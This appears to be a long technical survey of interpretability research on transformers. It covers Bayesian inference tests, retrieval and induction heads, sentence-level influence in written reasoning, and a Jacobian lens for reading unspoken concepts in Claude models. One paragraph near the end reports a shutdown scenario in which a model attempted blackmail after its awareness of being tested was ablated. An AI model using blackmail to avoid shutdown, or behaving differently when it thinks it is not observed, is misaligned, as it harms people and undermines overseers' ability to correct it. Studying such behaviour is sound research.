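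The hidden Markov task is more demanding because the model has to keep updating its belief as it reads a sequence. Each sequence has five hidden states and its own transition and symbol probabilities, which are given in a header. Agarwal and colleagues report an average error of 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 observations, the length used in training. The error rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 observations and 0.029 at 50, with no jump at the training length, which suggests that the model learned a rule it can keep applying to longer sequences. A variant without attention in its top two layers did well at 20 observations but had an error of 1.79 bits at 50.

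They then compared four architectures. An LSTM is an older network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory. Mamba also has a fixed-size memory but updates it in a way that depends more flexibly on the input. The MLP received the whole sequence at once, with no attention or memory. In the recall task, the model read 16 cue-target pairs, then had to give the target for a repeated cue, much as an induction head would.

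| Architecture | Bijection error | Hidden Markov error | Recall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 0.007 bits | 0.049 bits | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 bits | 0.024 bits | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 bits | 0.411 bits | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 bits | 0.40 bits | not given |

The LSTM could track which outputs had been used but failed to update beliefs about a changing state or to look up a cue. Mamba beat the transformer on the hidden Markov task but was slower to learn recall. Agarwal and colleagues note that other training procedures might narrow these gaps.

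The transformer's hidden Markov error in this comparison is about 650 times the 0.000075 bits reported elsewhere in the same paper. The paper attributes the difference to using a smaller model here to match the others, but it lists this model at 2.7 million parameters and the better one at 2.68 million. The better model's stated dimensions, nine layers of width 256, imply about 7 million, so it is unclear how closely the two models were matched. Even the larger error is far below the LSTM's and the MLP's.

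The researchers found three patterns in the trained transformers and later looked for them in language models. The keys for different inputs were nearly perpendicular, attention narrowed from layer to layer, and the vectors written by late attention layers lay along a curve ordered by posterior entropy.

### Choosing between kinds of rule

In the earlier wind tunnels, the kind of rule was always known in advance. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, July 2026) made the kind of rule uncertain too. Half its sequences used an arbitrary one-to-one mapping of the numbers 0 to 15, and half used a rotation, which adds the same amount to every number and wraps around at 16.

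Suppose the model is given 3 → 7 and 10 → 14, which both fit "add 4". If the rule is a rotation, the probability of these outputs is 1/16, because the first output determines the second. If it is an arbitrary mapping, the probability is 1/16 × 1/15, because the second output can be any of the 15 remaining values. The evidence favors the simpler class, rotations, because it allows fewer combinations of outputs and so gives each one a higher probability. With equal priors, a rotation is 15 times as likely as an arbitrary mapping, and its posterior is 15/16, or 94%. A third matching pair raises it to 99.5%.

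A transformer with 2.8 million parameters learned this to within 0.12 bits when each token always stood for the same number. When the tokens had new meanings in every sequence, defined in a header, the error was 1.28 bits. A model with 316 million parameters did hardly better, at 1.17 bits. New symbols that kept one meaning throughout training caused no difficulty. The model could also learn to read the header when that was its only task, so the difficulty was in using what it had read to do the arithmetic.

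Changing the meanings did not increase the error when the rule needed no arithmetic. In one test, the structured mappings swapped numbers in pairs, so that 3 → 9 implied 9 → 3. The error was 0.011 bits with fixed meanings and 0.009 bits with changing ones. Dalal and colleagues propose that a head could solve this task by finding where the current input had appeared as an output and copying the input that led to it, which is close to induction, but they did not look for such a head.

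The model failed to learn rules of the form y = ax + b, even with fixed number tokens. Its error was 1.11 bits, and a model nine times as large also failed. The rotation model had succeeded only after a long plateau or with a special training schedule, and the researchers tried neither longer training nor such a schedule for these rules. The failure may therefore come from the training rather than from a limit on what transformers can compute.

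The researchers also gave the pair-swapping task to commercial models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o was wrong by 0.60 bits on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.55. However, they told the models only that the mapping was one-to-one, not that half the mappings swapped numbers in pairs, which they assumed when calculating the "correct" posterior. The measurement was also rough. For Claude, they estimated each distribution from 20 samples, which for an even choice among 16 numbers gives an entropy about 0.6 bits too low on average. Claude's error of 0.55 bits could therefore come largely from the measurement.

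### Looking for the same patterns in language models

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, searched for the wind-tunnel patterns in models with up to 14 billion parameters, plus larger ones that use only some of their parameters for each token. They took three internal measurements:

- They collected the value vectors at the end of each prompt in the last layer and found the principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. If uncertainty dominates, one direction should account for most of the variation and track the entropy of the next-token prediction.
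- They measured how close the columns of each key matrix were to perpendicular, using the average absolute cosine of the angles between them. A cosine of 0 means a right angle.
- They calculated the entropy of the attention weights in each layer to see whether attention narrowed with depth.

Prompts from a single domain should resemble the wind tunnels more closely than mixed prompts do, because they require fewer kinds of inference. In Llama-3.2-1B, the top two components explained 51% of the variation on mixed prompts and 74% on mathematics prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, they explained 21% and 48%. The share changed little in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the increase may not come from inference, because mathematics prompts also share vocabulary and style.

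To test whether the models update on evidence, they wrote prompts with 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 labelled examples, such as "happy is positive", followed by a word to classify. They compared the entropy of each model's prediction with a Bayesian calculation. In the table, the third column is the strength of the rank correlation between the main component and the Bayesian entropy:

| Model | Calibration error | Correlation with Bayesian entropy | Fall in attention entropy |
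| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.23 bits | 0.79 | 65% |
| Phi-2 | 0.31 bits | about 0.80 | 86% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.36 bits | about 0.65 | 31% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.44 bits | about 0.70 | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.59 bits | 0.03 | 5% |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most of these models move along an axis of uncertainty as evidence accumulates. They attribute DeepSeek-V2-Lite's poor result to the way it compresses keys and values, but it is the only model in the table that does this, and it also differs from the others in other ways. The researchers used final hidden states instead of value vectors for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, so the correlations for these two models are not strictly comparable with the rest.

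### Are the calibration errors small?

The Bayesian calculation starts with an unknown probability θ that a word is positive, with every value equally likely. After a positive and b negative labels,

posterior of θ ∝ (0.1 + 0.8θ)ᵃ × (0.9 − 0.8θ)ᵇ

Agarwal and colleagues describe their reference value as the entropy of this posterior. But θ is continuous, and its entropy, as usually defined, starts at 0 and becomes negative, so it cannot be the target for the entropy of a predicted word. The sensible target would be the entropy of the final word's label, which is at most 1 bit.

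For comparison, a simple model could ignore the examples and always give the two labels equal probability, which has an entropy of 1 bit. After eight positive labels out of eight, the correct probability that the next label is positive is 0.81, which has an entropy of 0.70 bits, so this model's error would be 0.30 bits. Leaving out the label noise that the calculation assumes raises the error to 0.49 bits. The error is smaller with fewer or less one-sided examples. Even if every prompt had unanimous labels, the model's average error over the five prompt lengths would be about 0.12 bits with the noise and 0.20 bits without it. All five language models had larger errors than this.

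The correlations in the table could still reflect real updating, but a simpler possible explanation is that the direction only tracks prompt length. Such a direction would also correlate with uncertainty, because uncertainty tends to fall as the number of examples rises.

The researchers used shuffled labels to control for a length effect. They expected shuffling to remove the evidence and leave the posterior flat, and movement along the axis largely disappeared. But the formula depends only on the label counts a and b. Changing "happy is positive, sad is negative, joyful is positive" to "happy is negative, sad is positive, joyful is positive" still leaves two positive labels and one negative, so the posterior stays the same. A model that followed the formula should not have reacted to the change. The models' reaction is evidence against a pure length effect, but it suggests that they responded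 to whether the labels fitted the words, which this Bayesian calculation leaves out.

### Are the keys unusually perpendicular?

Judging whether training makes keys more perpendicular requires a baseline for random keys. Agarwal and colleagues give this baseline as 0.02 to 0.04 in one place, about 0.11 in another and 0.40 to 0.45 in a third, where lower scores mean more perpendicular keys. They also report 0.35 to 0.45 for Pythia's weights before training. Trained models scored between 0.034 and 0.18, which is much more perpendicular than a baseline of 0.40 but less perpendicular than one of 0.02.

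For random directions in d dimensions, the expected value is approximately

√(2 / (πd))

The columns they compared have as many entries as the residual stream, so d should be the width of the stream. The 0.11 comes from using the size of a single head, 64, instead. With the correct width, the formula gives:

| Model | Width | Random directions | Measured in early layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
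| Phi-2 | 2,560 | 0.016 | 0.034–0.051 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 0.018 | 0.15–0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 0.025 | 0.11–0.13 |

All three models' keys are less perpendicular than random ones. The high values for untrained Pythia would change how to interpret this result if they are correct, but they are surprising because initial weights are normally drawn independently, which should give values close to the formula's.

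The toy results are also close to what random vectors would give. Agarwal and colleagues measured 0.052 in the bijection model and compared it with 0.082 for random vectors in 192 dimensions, but the formula gives 0.058 for that width. The hidden Markov model's value was 0.061, above the 0.050 that the formula gives for its width of 256. The toy study measured the keys of actual tokens, whereas the language model study measured columns of the weight matrix. Perpendicular columns would not show that different hypotheses have perpendicular keys, so even a clear result in the large models would not confirm the toy finding.

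Some of the other numbers also conflict. One section reports that the main component of Pythia-410M explains 79.6% of the variation on mixed prompts, another reports 12–25%, and a third reports 84%. A figure caption describes the narrowing of attention as strong in Llama-3.2-1B and weak in Pythia-410M, but the percentages in the results show the reverse. These discrepancies matter because the study's causal test used Pythia-410M.

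### Cutting the entropy axis

If a model used the uncertainty axis to make its predictions, removing the axis should make them worse. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the main component u in each of five layers of Pythia-410M and removed it from every value vector v:

v′ = v − (v · u) u

Cutting all five layers at once lowered the correlation between the axis and the model's own entropy from 0.27 to 0.07. The calibration error and the correlation with the Bayesian answer changed by less than 1%. Cutting random directions left the axis intact and slightly improved calibration.

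The researchers concluded that the axis is a trace of the inference, not the mechanism that performs it. The result shows that predictions do not depend on this direction in these layers. It is weaker evidence about where the inference happens, because the residual stream could carry the same information past the cut. Pythia-410M may also have had little Bayesian behaviour to disrupt, since its error of 0.44 bits was larger than that of always guessing even odds.

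The main component correlated at about 0.70 with the calculated Bayesian entropy but only weakly with the model's own uncertainty (0.27 at the start). One would expect this if the component mostly tracked the number of examples in the prompt.

### A test that needs no prior

Calibration tests require the researcher to choose a prior, and a model may reasonably have a different one. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, avoided this by testing whether a model's predictions are consistent with each other. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian's predictions must form a martingale, which means that the expected value of the next prediction equals the current one:

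Σ_y P(y next) × P(heads after y) = P(heads next)

Suppose a coin has given three heads and one tail. Under the add-one rule, the probability of heads is 4/6. It rises to 5/7 after another head and falls to 4/7 after a tail, so its average after the next toss is 4/6 × 5/7 + 2/6 × 4/7 = 4/6, the same as before. If a model instead went from 4/6 to 0.80 after a head and 0.55 after a tail, the average would be about 0.72. Its probability of heads would then rise on average with the next toss, which is impossible under Bayesian updating that treats the tosses as interchangeable.

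Falck and colleagues found that language models violated this condition. This is stronger evidence against Bayesian updating than a poor calibration score, because a different prior over the coin's bias cannot explain it. The condition assumes that the model ignores order. A language model's next-token probabilities always define some consistent distribution over whole sequences, so a violation shows that the model does not treat the examples as interchangeable. This could be a fault in how the model handles position, or a reasonable result of training on text, where order usually matters. The violation fits the earlier finding that in-context learning is sensitive to the order of examples. Averaging a model's predictions over many orders of the same examples would help separate order effects from other departures.

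## Inference over long contexts and written reasoning

The induction circuit and GPT-2's circuit for choosing between two names each explain one prediction, made in a single pass through the model's layers. Current models search prompts of many thousands of tokens, and reasoning models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. The model runs a new pass for each token it writes, and that token becomes part of the input to all later passes.

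Even a perfect explanation of each forward pass would not show how much a step in the written reasoning affects the final answer. Suppose a model is working out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, and it is equally likely to start converting the number to decimal or to do something else. If it converts, it reaches the right answer 90% of the time; if it does something else, 40%. A circuit for that pass could explain why the two options were equally likely, and circuits for later passes could explain each digit of the conversion. But none of them would show that the decision to convert raised the chance of a right answer from 65% to 90%, because that depends on what the model would have written if it had not converted.

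### Heads that retrieve from long texts

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that find information in long prompts. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text and asks a question that only the needle answers. While the model writes its answer, a head earns credit for a token if the position it attends to most is in the needle and holds the token being written:

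retrieval score = needle tokens credited to the head / tokens in the needle

They averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. Across four model families, 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, their cut-off for a retrieval head, and 45% to 73% scored zero. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), a paper on optimising retrieval heads, gives heads credit by the same rule.

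The prefix-matching score, by contrast, averages attention weights on repeated random text, whatever the model outputs. A head that puts 0.45 of its attention on the right token and 0.55 on the first token of the text gets 0.45 towards prefix matching but no retrieval credit. If it puts 0.30 on the right token and less on every other token, it gets full retrieval credit but only 0.30 towards prefix matching.

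The two scores can still select the same head. Once a model has copied "Dolores" from a needle about Dolores Park, an induction head would attend to "Park", which would count toward its retrieval score. It could score well on most of the needle, although something else would have to find the first word from the question. Wu and colleagues described retrieval heads as distinct from induction heads but did not measure how many heads are both. Researchers could measure the overlap by scoring every head both ways and then ablating each group while leaving the other intact, as Yin and Steinhardt did with function-vector heads.

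Masking the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, brought every tested model's score on the needle test below 50, while masking random heads did much less harm. With fewer retrieval heads masked, a model might mention eating a sandwich but leave out Dolores Park, and with more masked, it invented an answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. When a model invented answers, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, as induction heads do when they have no match.

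Further training seems to leave retrieval heads in place. Retrieval scores in chat and long-context versions of a model correlated above 0.8 with those in the original. The correlation between model families was below 0.1, but this is weak evidence of a real difference, because heads at the same position in separately trained models don't correspond to each other.

Retrieval heads also affect written reasoning. In Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, masking them hardly changed accuracy when the model answered directly, but lowered it substantially when the model reasoned in writing first. With the heads masked, the model often missed details in the question. Wu and colleagues point out that each step of written reasoning may need to refer back to earlier text. Longer answers also give a damaged model more chances to make mistakes, which could explain part of the difference.

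### Order and position in the prompt

Long prompts often repeat the same token in several places, so a model needs a way to choose among the continuations. Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) studied this choice in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, using a method from research on human memory, where people who recall one item from a list tend to recall its neighbours next. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million and 353 million parameters and measured how attention varied with lag, the distance from the earlier copy of the current token. An induction head usually attends to lag +1, the token right after that copy.

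After subtracting a general preference for recent tokens, they fitted the attention at positive lags with an exponential curve:

attention at lag l = a e^(−l/τ)

For most induction heads, the decay constant τ was between 2 and 4 tokens. If τ is 3, attention falls to about 37% of its previous strength every three tokens. Attention did not fall off gradually at negative lags. These heads therefore retrieve a much narrower stretch of context than people do, and mainly in the forward direction.

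To test the effect on predictions, the researchers gave the models 500 common tokens in random order, then repeated one from the middle of the list. During training, the probability of the token at lag +1, the one that had followed the repeated token in the list, rose about tenfold. Ablating the heads with induction scores above 0.01, around 5% of the total, removed this preference. Ablating other heads in the same layers had a much smaller effect. The study's count of induction heads is less reliable because it used a different criterion, which identified four induction heads in an untrained model.

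Doubling the strength of the position embeddings raised the average induction score from 0.0024 to 0.0055 but reduced the number of induction heads from 20 to 13. The models predicted ordinary text equally well, so models with similar performance can divide induction among their heads quite differently.

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, extended the work to seven public models, including four transformers with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In their first experiment, each prompt repeated a token A several times, followed each time by different random tokens, and ended with A. They averaged the results over 5,000 such prompts to cancel out the effects of particular words. All seven models favoured the tokens that had followed A, but Mistral favoured those after later occurrences of A, and Falcon-Mamba those after earlier ones.

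The researchers then ablated between 1 and 100 of each transformer's strongest induction heads. In 13 of 16 comparisons, this lowered the average probability of the tokens after A more than ablating random heads did. The largest gap was in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where ablating 100 induction heads lowered the probability by 0.00022 and ablating random heads left it almost unchanged. The original probability was only about 0.001, so this was a drop of roughly a fifth. The random heads excluded the top 100 induction heads, but the researchers do not report matching them to the induction heads by layer. Such matching made a large difference in Crosbie and Shutova's experiments.

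Their second experiment required the models to distinguish similar episodes. Each prompt contained five three-token episodes, such as "B A H", "C A F" and "X A M", with 200 random tokens between them. If the prompt ended with "X A", the right continuation was "M". The models had to use the token before A as well as A itself, as with Saanum and colleagues' repeated chunks.

Most of the models gave the right token the highest probability, though the other four endings also received some. Ablating induction heads often spread the probability more evenly across the five. Ablating 50 or 100 random heads sometimes disrupted the predictions too. The paper's abstract reports the weakest recall for episodes in the middle of the prompt, but its results mostly describe better recall towards the end.

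Three of the seven models were recurrent or state-space models with a fixed-size memory. Mamba and Falcon-Mamba have no attention heads, so the researchers ablated channels, the individual dimensions of the update to the residual stream. Removing the top 5% of channels reduced the tendency to continue after A by 98% in Mamba and 93% in Falcon-Mamba, compared with 6% and 11% for random channels. Removing only 1% gave erratic results. In Mamba, for example, removing a random 1% of channels nearly doubled the signal.

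A few channels therefore carry much of the signal in these models, but this doesn't show that the channels work like induction heads. Bajaj and colleagues selected channels by their estimated effect on the correct token, which makes a drop in that token's probability likely. They selected the transformer heads by where the heads attended, which does not involve the answer. They do not claim that the channels and heads are equivalent.

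### Which sentences change the answer

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied written reasoning one sentence at a time. They used the reasoning model DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B and ten difficult mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

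To measure a sentence's importance, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started again just before it. They then compared the answers, leaving out restarts whose first sentence meant much the same as the original:

importance = KL(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after the original)

In the example of converting 66666, the right answer follows 90% of the time after the original sentence and 40% of the time after a different one. If all the wrong continuations give the same answer, the importance is

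0.4 ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.1) = 0.75 nats

Half the restarts would choose conversion anyway. Including them would raise the comparison's accuracy to 65% and lower the measured importance to 0.23 nats.

That example is a simplified version of a real case. The model first reasoned that five base-16 digits need four binary digits each, or 20 in total. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the right answer is 19. In the resampled continuations, accuracy fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model began converting to decimal. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, missed this turning point because the model had not yet done the calculation.

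Across the solutions, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered more than those that carried out calculations, which the older method had ranked highest. A calculation may be necessary for the answer but almost certain to appear once the model has chosen a plan, so resampling attributes more of the effect to the plan.

Bogdan and colleagues also looked for "receiver heads", attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. These heads mostly attended to sentences about planning, doubt or checking, and ablating them lowered accuracy more than ablating random heads did. But the attention a sentence received from receiver heads correlated only weakly with its effect on later sentences (average rank correlation 0.22), and it also depended on the sentence's position in the solution.

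A third method blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how the predictions in each later sentence change. In the binary problem, it linked the decision to recheck the answer of 20 (sentence 12) to the discovery of a conflict with 19 (sentence 43) and the final explanation of the mistake (sentence 66). Its results correlated only modestly with those from resampling, at 0.20 on average and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention aims to measure direct effects, while resampling includes indirect ones. Blocking also gives the model an input unlike those in its training.

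These methods can trace influence across thousands of tokens, but they reveal little about the computation that produces it. For example, they can show that sentence 12 affects sentence 66 without showing what the heads read from sentence 12 or how the MLPs used it. Two models with different circuits could therefore produce the same map of influence between sentences. The methods can also underrate a sentence when another one is enough to reach the same conclusion, much as ablation underrates a head that has a backup.

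### Steps the model does not write down

A model may also use intermediate conclusions that never appear in its text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced a way to read some of these conclusions in Anthropic's Claude models. The method starts from the model's output and does not assume any circuit from a toy model.

The method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates which words an internal vector tends to make the model say, now or later. The researchers changed the residual stream h_ℓ at layer ℓ very slightly and calculated how much the final layer's vectors would change at the same position and all later ones. They averaged these rates of change over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J_ℓ:

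J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The second line gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, an older method, omits J_ℓ and applies the unembedding directly to h_ℓ. Each token has a direction at each layer, and the J-space consists of vectors that are combinations of a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

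For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. The researchers then swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, leaving the rest of the vector unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

On 50 similar two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept made the predicted new answer the most likely one 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This swap worked best about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. That is evidence against the objection that the "ant" direction might already contain some of the answer 6.

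Another test checked whether the J-space matters more than other representations of the same concept. The researchers averaged the model's internal vectors over prompts that implied a concept in different ways, then split the result into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. They tried swapping each part on 90 questions:

| What they swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
| --- | --- |
| The J-lens directions for the two words | 60% |
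| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for about 10% to 15% of the variation but had most of the effect. The rest had a smaller effect, much of which depended on later layers writing the concept into the J-space.

Some tasks do not depend on the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space after a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The lens can therefore fail to show information that the model is using, or show a concept that has no effect on the task.

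Written reasoning seems to reduce the need for these unspoken steps. At each position, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions, except those for words the model was about to say. At its strongest, this ablation cut accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but hardly affected multiple-choice knowledge questions. On mathematics word problems, Sonnet 4.5 coped with the ablation much better when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. They suggest that the written text stores intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to hold.

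The J-space can also influence what a model writes in its reasoning. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an assistant that discovered an executive's affair and learned that he planned to shut the assistant down. The model called the situation a test in its written reasoning in 71% of runs, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it called the situation a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail 13 times. The drop to 3% is limited evidence of an influence on reasoning, because removing directions that make a model say such words could simply stop it from writing them. The blackmail attempts show that the removal also changed what the model did.

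The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness in which a small amount of information becomes available to many mental processes at once. The study takes no position on whether Claude has experiences, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* concludes that the results do not settle the question. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache discussed the work with Anthropic while it was in progress. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), notes that the report changed partly in response to their questions.

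The lens can also identify only concepts that fit in a single token, so a reader has to recognise "prompt" and "injection" as parts of one idea. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates them. Some lists make no sense to the researchers. The lens finds almost nothing in roughly the first third of the layers, which could mean that those layers hold no such concepts or that the lens cannot detect them.

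The lens also does not identify the components that computed "spider" or used it to find the number of legs. To start identifying such components, the researchers looked for heads whose OV circuits pass on J-lens directions intact, a test that resembles the copying tests on toy models. They selected the top 1% of heads in the layers where the J-space is active. In a separate experiment, they inserted a concept into the model's internal vectors and asked the model whether it detected one. Ablating the selected heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while ablating random heads from the same layers did not reduce it. The selected heads evidently help carry these concepts between positions, but the OV test does not explain what determines where they attend.
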